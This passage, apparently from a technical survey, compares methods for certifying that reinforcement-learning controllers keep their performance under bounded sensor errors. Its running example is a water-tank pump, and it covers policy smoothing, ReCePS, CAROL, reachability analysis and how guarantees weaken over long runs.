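| 3 | 0.131 | 0.161 | 84% |
| 6.7 | 0.036 | 0.103 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.203 | 80% |

The best λ recovers the 90% from the earlier formula, and every other value gives less. Mu and colleagues tune λ for this reason.

The ReCePS paper also argues that its floor is at least as high as that of Kumar and colleagues, and it reports higher floors on CartPole and Freeway. With unlimited runs, no valid method that uses only the returns can give a higher floor than Kumar and colleagues' formula. Suppose a plant's return depends only on the first noisy reading and never rises as that reading increases. Raising the reading by B then lowers the probability of reaching each threshold by exactly the amount in the formula, so the area under the shifted curve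 is the true worst-case mean for that distribution of returns. ReCePS can therefore improve the floor only by losing less to sampling error. In the tank example, there is plenty of room for that with DKW, but only four points with Clopper–Pearson intervals.

The difference in computing time does not matter much either. On CartPole, ReCePS takes 0.016 seconds per budget and the older calculation takes 0.039 seconds, while simulating the runs takes many minutes.

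ReCePS can also handle budgets in other norms, such as an l1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute errors over the whole run. For this case, Mu and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any outcome. Their formula cannot be right as printed, since with σ = 0.2 it gives a distance of 0.32 for a perturbation of zero. Li and colleagues prove the standard version, 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where ε is now the l1 budget for the run.

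For Gaussian noise, this certificate is weaker than the l2 certificate. The l2 size of a set of errors is never larger than its l1 size, so errors within an l1 budget of 0.212 are also within an l2 budget of 0.212. The l2 formula then guarantees 90% good runs, while total variation guarantees only 59%, as in the first row of the table. Benefiting from an l1 limit would require a different kind of noise or a proof that uses the limit more fully.

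The method also covers an attacker who changes the policy's actions instead of its readings. The budget is then the number of changed actions, and the policy must choose its own actions partly at random. In CartPole, Mu and colleagues made the policy pick the worse action with a probability of 0.16 or 0.3 and certified it against up to 10 changed actions. Few operators would accept even the lower rate of deliberate errors in a pump controller.

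### Giving bad runs more weight

In place of the mean, Li and colleagues certify the exponential utility

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)]

where X is the return and β is negative. For small β, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The utility never exceeds the mean, and a floor under U is therefore also a floor under the mean return.

The choice of β matters a great deal. If the return is measured as a share of a perfect run, a policy that always scores 0.80 has the same mean as one that scores 1 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest. Their utilities are 0.80 and 0.75 with β = −0.6, but 0.80 and 0.32 with β = −5. A certificate has to state both β and the scale of the reward, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the ranking of policies as multiplying β by ten.

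Li and colleagues use the ReCePS optimization with −exp(βX) in place of the return and convert the result back into a utility. For the tank, one can also compute the utility directly from the shifted distribution, because the same attack is worst for every threshold. With β = −5, the utility falls from 0.97 without an attack to a guaranteed 0.71, while the guaranteed mean is 0.96. The difference comes almost entirely from runs with a return of 0, whose share may rise from 0.1% to 2.1%.

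A utility of 0.71 is hard to interpret on its own, but it does limit how likely bad runs are. The probability of a return of x or less is at most exp(−|β|(U − x)), which is 10% for x = 0.25. The shifted distribution gives 2.1% for the same event without any choice of β. The distribution is the better format for reporting to an operator. The utility is more useful for comparing or training policies, where a single number is necessary.

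To calculate the divergence, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, because an early error affects everything that follows. Mu and colleagues likewise put the whole budget into the first perturbation to simplify the analysis. For l2 budgets, a certificate calculated this way also covers errors in later observations. The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma limits how far any adaptive attacker can change the probability of any outcome, and the hockey-stick divergence depends only on those probabilities. The same holds for l1 budgets, because any perturbation within an l1 budget is also within an l2 budget of the same size. With another divergence or another kind of noise, an engineer would need a new proof that one early perturbation is the worst case.

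### Comparing the certificates

| Certificate | Attacker | Limit on the errors | What has a floor | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing, Kumar and colleagues | Adaptive | l2, whole run | Probability of any outcome; mean return | Simulated runs | 10,000 runs |
| CROP global bounds, Wu and colleagues | Fixed list of errors; adaptive by Kumar's theorem | l2, each step | Mean or percentile of the return | Simulated runs | 10,000 runs |
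| CROP-LoRE, Wu and colleagues | Adaptive | l2, each step | Return from one starting state | Q-values; deterministic simulator that can go back to earlier states | 10,000 evaluations per state; exponential in the worst case |
| ReCePS, Mu and colleagues | Adaptive, if one early error is the worst case | l2 or l1, whole run; number of changed actions | Mean return | Simulated runs | 11,000 runs and a small optimization |
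| Risk-sensitive, Li and colleagues | As for ReCePS | l2 or l1, whole run | Exponential utility of the return | Simulated runs | As for ReCePS |

Policy smoothing with Clopper–Pearson intervals is the best method to start with for the tank. It allows for a varying inflow and an adaptive attacker, and one set of runs provides the mean, the percentiles and the probability of a bad hour. CROP-LoRE is worth adding for a few short, critical situations, such as the minutes after a high-level alarm, with the inflow fixed at a recorded worst case.

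Of these methods, only CROP-LoRE accounts for how the plant responds to a wrong command. If the pump stops ten seconds too early, the water level barely changes, but a proof can use that fact only if it includes a model of the tank.

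## Carrying interval bounds through a plant model

With a model of the tank, an engineer can follow every water level that sensor errors could lead to, one decision after another. The calculation starts from a set of possible true states and repeats four steps:

1. Widen the set by the sensor errors, which gives every reading the policy could receive.
2. Bound the network's output over those readings, as for a single action.
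3. Put the possible states and commands through the plant model, which gives a set containing every possible next state.
4. Start the next decision from that set.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) developed this procedure for networks with noisy sensors. The system never enters a forbidden region if none of the computed sets touches it, and it reaches a goal if the last set lies inside the goal region. Because the sets may be larger than necessary, the procedure can fail to prove a true claim, but it never proves a false one. The guarantee applies to the policy without added noise, holds against an attacker who reacts to everything that happens, and needs no confidence level if the model is right. A complete claim must also specify the initial states, the permitted perturbations, the time step, the horizon, and the goal and unsafe states. These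 are the items listed in the definition in *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a verifier for nonlinear plants.

### The pump in the loop

This example uses the two-unit pump network again, with an assumed steady inflow of 50 m³/h, a pump that removes 200 m³/h and a tank with a floor area of 28 m². In the 10 seconds between decisions, the level rises by 5 mm with the pump off and falls by 15 mm with it on. Putting the sensor errors into the margin formulas gives the possible commands at each true level.

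| True level | Possible commands | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.85 m | Off | Level rises |
| 4.85 to 5.05 m | On or off | Either |
| 5.05 to 6.00 m | On | Level falls |
| 6.00 to 6.23 m | On or off | Either |
| Above 6.23 m | Off | Level rises until the tank overflows |

Once the level is between 4.835 and 5.055 m, it stays there. The pump can be off only when the level is at or below 5.05 m, so one step cannot raise it above 5.055 m. The pump can be on only when the level is above 4.85 m, so one step cannot lower it below 4.835 m. Such a range is called an invariant set, and checking a single step is enough to prove that the level stays inside it for a run of any length.

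The same sets also give a lower bound on the return. Suppose the safe band is 4.5 to 5.5 m and the run starts at 6.00 m. The pump is certain to run, the level enters the band at the 34th decision, and it cannot leave afterwards. The return is therefore at least 327 out of 360 in every run. For other rewards, adding up the lowest reward in each set gives a lower bound. This bound can be below the return of any real run, because the worst states at successive decisions may belong to different runs.

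The last row of the table shows a serious fault that an action certificate would miss. At 7 m, the command stays the same under errors nearly eight times as large as those the sensors produce, but that command is "off", and the tank overflows after 100 minutes.

Calculating backwards from the overflow also gives the starting levels that might lead to it, which here begin at 6.00 m. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) recommends calculating forwards to check a given worst-case start and backwards to find which states are safe. Everett and colleagues give both methods, but their backward method assumes perfect readings.

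### Why the sets grow

The tank calculation treated each range of levels separately. A program that carries a single interval gives much looser bounds. If the interval overlaps the zone around 5 m, both commands are possible, and the program applies both to every level in the interval. The interval's lower end drops by 15 mm and its upper end rises by 5 mm at each decision, so after an hour it is more than 7 m wide.

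A plant with a continuous command shows the cause more clearly. Let x be the level's deviation from its target in metres, and let the controller add or remove water to change the level by u:

x⁺ = x + u, with u = −0.5(x + e) and |e| ≤ 0.01

Here x⁺ is the next deviation and e is the gauge's error. Substituting u gives x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5e, so a run that starts on target never deviates by more than 0.01 m. A program using plain intervals first bounds u and then adds that interval to the one for x. If x lies within ±r, then u lies within ±0.5(r + 0.01), and their sum lies within ±(1.5r + 0.005). After n decisions, the bound on the deviation is 0.01(1.5ⁿ − 1).

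| Decisions | Largest true deviation | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 m | 0.0050 m |
| 2 | 0.0075 m | 0.0125 m |
| 5 | 0.0097 m | 0.066 m |
| 10 | 0.0100 m | 0.57 m |
| 20 | 0.0100 m | 33 m |

After 200 seconds, the interval allows a deviation of 33 m in a 10 m tank. It includes the case where the level is at its highest and the controller adds the most water it ever would, although the controller adds water only when the reading is low. This is the dependency problem, the same loss that occurred between the two hidden units of the pump network. It is worse in a closed loop because the loss compounds at every decision, and because a good controller works by cancelling deviations and the interval calculation ignores that cancellation.

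Everett and colleagues measured the effect on a double integrator, a plant in which a push changes an object's speed, which in turn changes its position. They used a network with ten hidden units, a run of five decisions and perfect sensors. The table gives the excess area of the computed set relative to the smallest box around simulated runs.

| Method | Excess area | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Network and plant bounded separately | 654,556 times | 0.02 s |
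| Linear bounds on both together | 1,590 times | 0.02 s |
| The same, with the starting set in 16 pieces | 34 times | 0.26 s |
| Semidefinite program, a slower and tighter optimization | 207 times | 43 s |
| The same, with the starting set in 16 pieces | 12 times | 670 s |

Bounding the two together reduced the excess about 400-fold at no extra cost.

### Keeping the correction tied to the level

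**Linear relaxation of the whole loop.** The second method in the table replaces the network with an upper and a lower line and substitutes these into the plant's equation before finding the worst state and sensor error. In the small plant, this leaves 0.5x − 0.5e, and the bound never exceeds 0.01 m. With a real network, the two lines differ wherever a hidden unit is undecided, so some excess remains in the bound at each step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the same approach for nonlinear plants, with the controller and plant given to the verifier as one function. The plant may itself be a neural network.

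**Zonotopes.** A box also loses the link between state variables. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates its state 45 degrees around the origin at each step. After eight steps every state is back where it started, but a program that draws a new upright box around the set at each step ends with a box 16 times as wide. A zonotope avoids this by storing a centre plus a sum of error terms, each multiplied by a symbol ξ between −1 and 1, and reusing the same symbol wherever the same error appears. In the small plant, the deviation after one decision is −0.005ξ₁. The second command adds 0.0025ξ₁ − 0.005ξ₂, giving −0.0025ξ₁ − 0.005ξ₂, which is at most 0.0075, the exact answer. Each decision adds symbols, so programs eventually have to merge some of them and lose a little precision.

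The symbols can also describe drift better than a per-step bound. A calibration offset that stays constant for a run needs only one symbol. If the small plant's controller reacted three times as strongly, with u = −1.5(x + e), errors that change freely could cause a deviation of 0.03 m, but a constant offset could cause only 0.015 m.

If the plant is nonlinear, the program can use a Taylor model, which replaces the plant's equations with a polynomial plus a small interval for the remainder. For example, water drains through a hole at a rate proportional to the square root of the water level. Within 0.05 m of 6 m, that root is 2.4495 + 0.2041d plus a remainder smaller than 0.00004 in size, where d is the level minus 6 m. Nearly all of the outflow is then still expressed in terms of the level, so it can cancel against other terms.

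Splitting a set into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds on the network, which is why 16 pieces helped so much on the double integrator. Splitting the starting set doesn't help with the small plant, because it already starts from a single point and all the growth in the bound comes from sensor noise. The program has to split again at every decision. If it cuts the range of deviations into pieces 0.002 m wide each time, plain intervals settle at a bound of 0.012 m instead of growing to 33 m. This takes 12 pieces for one state variable, but a plant with six variables would need about three million at the same resolution.

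In the small plant, deviations of up to 0.01 m form an invariant set, because the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.01 m. Checking one step therefore proves the bound for all time. Plain intervals cannot find any invariant set for this plant, because they turn a bound of r on the deviation into 1.5r + 0.005, which is always larger. An invariant set avoids the build-up over many steps, but it still requires a method that keeps the dependency within one step. The engineer also has to guess a suitable set, and the network's bounds must be tight across all of it.

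### CAROL and learned plant models

An engineer may not have usable equations for a walking robot. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) use recorded steps to train a second network that predicts the next state. Their method, CAROL, assumes that the plant's randomness is Gaussian, with a spread that does not depend on the state.

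To certify a policy, CAROL fixes a randomly drawn starting state and sequence of disturbances. It then carries intervals through the sensor noise, the policy and the learned model, adding a margin for model error to each predicted state, and sums the lowest possible reward at each step. The average over many draws is a lower bound on the expected return, assuming the worst sensor errors but averaging over the plant's randomness. During training, CAROL applies the same calculation one step at a time to penalize policies whose lower bound is far below their ordinary reward. This roughly doubles the training computation per step.

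Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a state that starts at 1, a policy whose action equals its reading, and sensor errors of up to 0.5. The next state is the old state plus the action and some noise, and the reward is the state plus the action. Over two steps, the expected return is 6 without sensor errors, and the intervals give a range of 4 to 8. The lower bound of 4 is the exact worst case because this policy pushes the state further from zero, so there is no cancellation between state and action for the intervals to miss. With an action of −0.5 times the reading, which returns the state towards zero as most controllers do, the intervals give a lower bound of −0.125, while the true worst case is 0.125.

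#### What model error does to the claim

The paper's main theorem makes two deductions from the computed floor:

true worst-case return ≥ floor − √(V/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^H) × C

The first deduction covers sampling error, where V is the variance of the floor between draws, N is the number of draws and δ is the chance that the statement is wrong. Each published result uses 25 starting states, so N = 25. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the deduction is 0.89 standard deviations.

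The second deduction accounts for error in the learned model. The chance that this error exceeds the margin at any one step is δ_E, which the experiments set to 10%. The probability that the model stays within its margin throughout a run is then 35% for 10 steps, 12% for 20, and practically zero for the 1,000 steps of a full episode. For runs in which the model exceeds its margin, the theorem subtracts C, a bound on how far off the reward can then be.

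C grows with the horizon, and the printed formula appears to underestimate it. The proof includes the effect of a wrong state on the next action but omits its direct effect on the next state. That direct effect is large in a tank, where the next level depends mostly on the present one. When it is included, the error in the small plant can grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, as the plain intervals did, and C is about 64 times larger for a 20-step horizon than for a 10-step one.

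The theorem also requires the 10% figure to hold for every state and action. Yang and colleagues measured it on held-out data from recorded runs, but an attacker may push the robot into states that those runs never reached. Their published floors include the margin for model error at each step but neither of the theorem's two deductions. The floors are therefore useful for comparing policies but are not yet guarantees for the real plant.

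#### Results on simulated robots

The experiments used four simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Yang and colleagues trained the policies for l-infinity errors of 0.05 or 0.075, but certified them for only 1/255, or about 0.004, because the interval bounds widen so quickly. Even then, CAROL could not certify a good return for Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20. When they assumed a perfect model, Walker2d's certified lower bounds on return stayed good over longer horizons, so model error caused much of the difficulty in certifying that robot.

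CAROL's floors were consistently higher than those of policies trained by other methods, including the robust training of Zhang and colleagues. Under a simulated attack at the full training error, the results were closer:

| Robot | Ordinary training, under attack | Zhang's robust training, under attack | CAROL, under attack | CAROL, true readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,874 | 3,214 | 3,201 | 3,290 |
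| Walker2d | 3,617 | 4,444 | 3,774 | 3,784 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,315 | 3,232 | 3,962 | 5,822 |
| Ant | 406 | 5,327 | 5,362 | 5,697 |

These scores come from whole episodes under one kind of attack, so a stronger attack might lower them. No certificate supports them at this error size and episode length.

CAROL differs from policy smoothing in that it bounds the perturbation at each step instead of setting a budget for the whole run, and it certifies a policy without added noise. Yang and colleagues argue that policy smoothing assumes a weaker attacker, whose perturbations random noise smooths out. That is misleading, because the noise is part of the policy and does not restrict the attacker.

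### What closed-loop verifiers can prove

If the plant's equations are known, existing tools can do much more. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's friendly competition for tools that verify plants with neural-network controllers. Four tools ran on 12 benchmarks on the same server. CORA uses a form of zonotope with polynomial terms, CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

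| Plant | State variables | Decisions | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 50 | All four, in 0.1 to 3 s |
| Unicycle reaching a target | 4 | 50 | Three tools, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor reaching an altitude | 12 | 50 | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 30 | All four, in 2 to 33 s |
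| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | None |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | CORA in 227 s, from a smaller starting set |

The results depended heavily on splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. For the obstacle task, it needed 640 pieces with a controller trained the ordinary way, on single points, but only 25 with one trained on sets of states. JuliaReach, which did not split the quadrotor's set, proved the property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction.

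CartPole is the only benchmark with more decisions than the tank, which has 360. CORA succeeded on CartPole after the starting range of each variable was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the other tools fail because decisions are so frequent, since each one adds some excess to the computed set.

The benchmark closest to an on/off pump is an aircraft system that chooses among nine instructions to climb or descend. At every decision, CROWN-Reach proves that all the states in the current set lead to the same instruction, then moves the set forward. This proof is an action certificate inside the loop. Assuming a fixed rule for the pilot's response, CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stays clear for ten decisions from two of four initial climb rates. Simulation found a violation for each of the other two.

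Small changes in the model can change whether a property holds. In most of these benchmarks, the controller holds each command until the next decision, but immrax assumes the controller adjusts it continuously. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the required property, while immrax found a run that violates it. Both results can be correct because they apply to different models.

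None of these results covers measurement noise. The network receives the plant's exact state at every decision, and the only disturbance in any of them is an error of up to 0.0001 in the unicycle's acceleration. In related work, *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies a quadrotor over ten decisions under "state perturbations", but its equations put the same perturbed state into both the network and the plant, so the perturbations describe uncertainty about where the quadrotor is, not sensor error.

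An engineer can add sensor noise to these tools by widening the network's input at every decision, as in the first step of the procedure. Everett and colleagues did this for a quadrotor with six state variables, allowing errors of 0.001 in every reading and 0.005 in the plant's motion. They computed useful bounds for 12 decisions, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds. To cover an hour of the tank's operation, an engineer could use such bounds to prove that the level enters an invariant set and therefore stays there for the remaining decisions.

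## How certificates weaken as runs get longer

In their main tests, Kumar and colleagues certify policies on four tasks that last between about 100 and 999 decisions. The tank makes 8,640 decisions a day, so a guarantee that is strong over an hour can become too weak to be useful by the evening.

### The square-root law

If each error has an l2 size of at most ε, the squares of H errors add up to at most Hε². The run budget that covers them is therefore B = ε√H, and the policy-smoothing guarantee becomes

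Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

For the tank, ε is 0.0112 and σ is 0.2. A run is good if the level is in the safe band after at least 350 of every 360 decisions, or 8,400 in a day. We assume that at each run length, 99% of unattacked runs are good. The last column shows how much noise would keep the guarantee at 90%.

| Run | Decisions | Budget B | Guaranteed share of good runs | Level noise needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
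| 10 minutes | 60 | 0.087 | 97% | 0.8 m |
| 1 hour | 360 | 0.212 | 90% | 2.0 m |
| 2 hours | 720 | 0.300 | 80% | 2.9 m |
| 4 hours | 1,440 | 0.424 | 58% | 4.1 m |
| 8 hours | 2,880 | 0.600 | 25% | 5.7 m |
| 24 hours | 8,640 | 1.04 | 0.2% | 9.9 m |

The guarantee falls to 50% when the number of decisions H reaches (σΦ⁻¹(p)/ε)², which is about 1,730 decisions, or 4.8 hours. Doubling the noise σ or halving the sensor error ε quadruples this time.

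Keeping the certificate at 90% for a day requires σ ≈ 1.0, a standard deviation as large as the sensor's whole range. A single reading then gives almost no information about the level. A policy with memory could average its readings, but reducing the noise from 10 m to 0.5 m takes 400 readings, or 67 minutes, and the level rises by 2 m in that time if the pump is off.

The alternatives are no easier. With σ = 0.2, the policy would have to fail on fewer than 5 in 100 billion unattacked days, and proving that at 95% confidence would take more than 60 billion simulated days without a failure. Better sensors would also work, but the level gauge would have to be accurate to 1 cm and the flow meter to 0.2 m³/h, five times as accurate as the installed ones.

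The bounds of Wu and colleagues also depend on ε√H. If the unattacked mean stays at 358 out of 360, their lower bound on the mean reaches zero when runs last 83 minutes. Their percentile method, with 10,000 runs, gives no lower bound on the median for runs longer than about ten and a half hours.

If the noise budget is fixed for the whole run, the guarantee does not weaken as runs get longer, provided that the share of unattacked runs that are good stays the same. The decay occurs when the guarantee has to cover an error that recurs at every decision. For a short burst of interference with B = 0.212, the guarantee is 90% whether the run lasts an hour or a day, as long as 99% of unattacked runs are good at both lengths.

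### The full game of Pong

Kumar and colleagues document a related failure. In their main Pong test, the game ends after one goal, and the certified floor is higher than the score of an undefended policy under attack. In a full game, which ends when one side has 21 goals, the floor is lower than the undefended policy's score under attack, and the researchers call the certificate vacuous.

Their explanation is that the proof covers a worst-case game in which any perturbation can affect all later rewards as much as possible. In real Pong, only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over between rounds. To lower the average score, an attacker must disturb many rounds, and the l2 budget needed grows with the square root of the number of rounds disturbed. If losing one round takes an error of 0.2, losing nine takes 0.2 × √9 = 0.6. The proof must also cover a game in which a single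 error of 0.6 in the first frame loses every round. Increasing the noise in proportion to the budget would restore the guarantee, but the policy cannot play with that much noise.

Suppose the policy wins 99% of unattacked rounds and the errors within each round have an l2 size of up to σ. If the rounds were independent, a separate certificate for each would guarantee a 91% chance of winning it. A certificate for the whole game must allow for a total error of σ√21 by the 21st round, so it guarantees only a 1.2% chance of winning that round.

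Later certificates, including ReCePS by Mu and colleagues, keep the single budget. Wang and colleagues train policies for larger radii but certify them with Kumar's formula. They observe that the certified return "rapidly drops to zero" as the radius increases.

Li and colleagues' 2026 certificate covers a finite run and allows budgets in any l_p norm with finite p. To cover a fixed error bound at every step, the budget must grow as H^(1/p), where H is the number of steps. In the l1 norm it grows in proportion to H, so the tank's budget rises from 5.4 for an hour to 130 for a day. An l-infinity budget would stay constant, but their method excludes it.

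### One uncertified decision

Action certificates need no run budget, but long runs are still difficult for them because the argument that errors change nothing proceeds one decision at a time. If the plant is in the same state as it would be without errors, and the policy takes the same action, then the same disturbance leads to the same next state, where the next certificate applies. If errors can change one action, the plant may move to a state that the error-free run never visits. The remaining certificates are still valid, but they may apply to states the plant no longer reaches.

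Even a small share of uncertified decisions can make a long run unlikely to be fully certified. In BankHeist, 1.6% of actions had no certificate. If a tank policy had the same rate and its uncertified decisions occurred independently, 38% of ten-minute runs would be fully certified, but only 0.3% of one-hour runs. For 90% of day-long runs to be fully certified, no more than about one decision in 82,000 could lack a certificate.

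Full certification also applies only to the runs that someone has checked. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their Pong result, but they note that the game starts from a random position and consider it impractical to check every possible start.

When some decisions lack certificates, one can still find the worst return by simulating every sequence of actions that the errors could cause. Zhang and colleagues give the number of runs as n^m for n uncertified states with m possible actions each. This reverses the base and the exponent, since n successive choices among m actions produce m^n runs. For 20 uncertified pump commands with two possible actions each, the printed formula gives 20² = 400, while the correct number is 2²⁰, or about a million. At the same rate, a day has 480 such commands, which produce about 10¹⁴⁴ runs.

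The two-unit pump network from the earlier sections is even worse in this respect. Starting at 6 m with a steady inflow, it lowers the level for 64 decisions and then switches the pump on and off around 4.95 m. This level is the middle of the zone where sensor errors can change the command, so the other 296 decisions of the hour have no certificate. Sensor errors at those decisions could produce up to 2²⁹⁶ different runs, or about 10⁸⁹. Yet all these runs keep the level between 4.835 and 5.055 m, and none loses any reward.

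Most of these runs pass through the same states. With a steady inflow, the level depends only on how often the pump has run, so at most 12 levels are possible at any time. Tracking levels instead of runs leaves fewer than 4,000 cases for the hour. The tree search of Wu and colleagues also stores results to avoid repeating work, and its running time depends on the number of distinct states it explores. For Pong, they suggest compressing the steps in which the ball flies between the paddles.

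### Ways around the decay

Kumar's bound is the best possible without assumptions about the plant, so a better guarantee for long runs must either add an assumption or cover something else. The table compares the certified average number of decisions, out of 8,640 in a day, that leave the level in the safe band.

| Approach | What it requires | Certified average |
|---|---|---|
| Full day's budget at every decision | No further assumption | 18 |
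| Growing budget, decision by decision | No further assumption | 2,050 |
| Restart every hour | A known state at the start of each hour | 8,140 |
| Errors older than an hour have no effect | A stability proof for the plant and policy together | 7,770 |
| Worst case from a plant model | An exact model, here with steady inflow | 8,607 |

The first four rows use σ = 0.2 and assume a 99% chance that the level is in the band after each decision when there is no attack. The last row is for the two-unit network without noise, with the level starting at 6 m.

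#### Certifying each decision's reward

Using a budget of only ε√t for the reward at decision t raises the one-hour lower bound from 323 to 339 and the certified average over a day from 18 to about 2,050.

That total hardly grows after the first day, however long the run, because the guaranteed probability of being in the band is already down to 25% after eight hours.

#### Restarting the plant

If the operator brings the tank to a known level every hour and clears the policy's memory, each hour is a separate run with a budget of 0.212. Kumar's theorem then applies to each hour, even if the attacker remembers the earlier ones. It guarantees an average of at least 21.5 good hours out of 24, but the guaranteed probability that all 24 are good is only 0.897²⁴, or about 7%.

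Restarting takes time and requires a measurement that the sensor errors don't affect, such as one from a float switch at the target level. Lowering the level by 1 m takes 67 decisions, or 11 minutes.

Dividing the day into hours on paper does not have the same effect, because without a real restart the attacker can use one hour to create a bad starting level for the next. The one-hour certificate would have to hold from every level that the previous hour could leave, and each hour would have to end at one of those levels. Simulated runs from typical starting levels do not prove either of these conditions.

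#### Discounting later rewards

With a discount factor γ below 1, the total can have a useful floor even for an endless run. Kumar and colleagues train their policies with γ = 0.99 but certify the undiscounted total. Applying the discount to the step-by-step floors gives the following for the tank:

| γ | Time scale, 1/(1 − γ) decisions | Certified share of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17 minutes | 96% |
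| 0.999 | 2.8 hours | 73% |
| 0.9999 | 28 hours | 18% |

A discounted floor follows from the existing theorem, but it guarantees less. With γ = 0.99, a reward one hour into the run has 2.7% of the weight of an immediate one, and an overflow tomorrow has almost no effect on the total. I would not accept a discounted floor for a plant unless the discount reflected a real preference for earlier output.

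Zhang and colleagues' older bound, based on changes in the action probabilities, also does not depend on the horizon. Smoothing helps with its main weakness, since with σ = 0.2 sensor errors can change the action probabilities by at most 2.2 percentage points in any state. But for γ = 0.99 the bound still permits a loss of about 440, even though the largest possible return is 100.

#### Plants that forget old errors

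In a stable control loop, the effect of an error fades over time. If the reward at each decision depended only on the last 360 readings, a budget of 0.212 would cover every decision, and the guaranteed probability of being in the band would never fall below 90%.

In real loops, the effect of old errors fades gradually, and a small safety margin can cover what remains. In the plant with a continuous command from the previous section, the controller corrects half of the measured deviation. If two runs start at different levels but have the same sensor errors and noise, the gap between them halves at each decision. After 20 decisions, a gap of 10 m is down to 0.01 mm. The engineer can make the safe band 0.01 mm narrower at each end, certify the narrower band, and ignore all errors more than 20 decisions old.

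The on/off tank is harder because water that the pump removed by mistake stays out until the policy compensates. Whether the effect of an error fades therefore depends on the same policy that receives the wrong readings. The gap between two runs also doesn't always shrink. If their water levels lie just on either side of the switching point, the pump runs in one and stops in the other, which can leave the levels up to 20 mm apart. The certificates of Kumar, Mu, Wang and Li have no term for errors fading, so an engineer who wants to rely on this has to prove it for the plant and the smoothed policy together.

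#### Working backwards through a model

Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can compute a fixed policy's worst-case return directly. For each true state s, let V(s) be the lowest expected return from there on. It satisfies

V(s) = lowest value, over all permitted readings, of the expected (reward + γ × V(next state))

Each pass through all the states multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, whatever the initial guess. For a one-day run without discounting, the program sets γ to 1 and works backwards from the last decision in 8,640 passes. The result is exact for the given model, so the certificate does not become looser as the run gets longer.

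The theorem assumes that the attacker chooses each perturbation by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Zhang and colleagues show that finding the best attack is itself an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker's actions are the false readings, so remembering the past gives the attacker no advantage over the best such rule. The policy must also be memoryless, or its memory must be part of the state.

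The difficulty is that the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing the level into steps of 5 mm and the inflow into 100 values gives 200,000 states, and a day takes about 3.5 billion simple calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Six variables with 100 values each would give a trillion states. If the plant's variables are continuous, the program must also take the worst value over every cell that the next state could fall in, and this rounding can build up as the interval bounds did.

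#### Errors that stay constant

A calibration offset that stays constant during a run is much simpler to handle. The controller can draw one random offset at the start and add it to every reading, instead of drawing new noise each time. The sensor error then shifts only that one draw, so Cohen and colleagues' argument for a single input applies. The guarantee is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), which does not depend on the run length H.

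Much less noise is enough if the sensor error stays constant during a run. With σ = 0.02, the random offset has a standard deviation of 0.2 m in the level and 2 m³/h in the inflow. If 99% of runs are good with this offset, at least 96% are good under any such error within the bound, whether a run lasts an hour or a month. The certificate does not cover a gauge whose error changes during the run.

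## How large certified radii are and what training adds

The tank examples assumed a policy that still controls the level well when every reading has 2 m of noise. Only experiments can show whether training produces such policies. In published tests, the amount of noise a policy can tolerate varies more than a hundredfold between tasks, and the certified radii vary with it.

### Radii for single actions

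Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods, but included all nine only in CartPole and the driving simulation Highway. For each decision, they drew 10,000 noisy copies of the observation. They report averages over 10 runs, each with 500 decisions in the video games, 200 in CartPole and up to 30 in Highway.

The number of copies limits these radii. With 10,000 copies, a radius can be at most 2.25σ, because the allowance for sampling error moves the two averages to 0.988 and 0.012 even when every copy gives the best action the highest possible value and the runner-up the lowest. A policy that stops working at a small σ therefore cannot have a large certified radius. In the table, the Freeway radii are measured, and the others are the 2.25σ upper limit. RADIAL and SA-MDP are robust training methods, described below.

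| Task | Noise σ | Certified radius at each decision (l2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, almost any training | 0.01 to 0.03 | At most 0.02 to 0.07 |
| CartPole | 0.1, the largest tested | At most 0.23 |
| Freeway, RADIAL | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Freeway, SA-MDP | 4.0 | Above 2.0 |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1 in these tests. If the network receives 84×84 greyscale frames, the Freeway radius of 1.6 covers an error of 4.9 grey levels out of 255 on every pixel. It also covers a change from black to white in two pixels, but not in three. On the game's original 210×160 colour frames, the uniform error it covers falls to 1.3 levels.

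The Pong radii are too small to cover the error from an ordinary camera. Rounding each pixel of an 84×84 frame to a whole grey level creates an l2 error of about 0.095, which is more than the 0.07 in the table.

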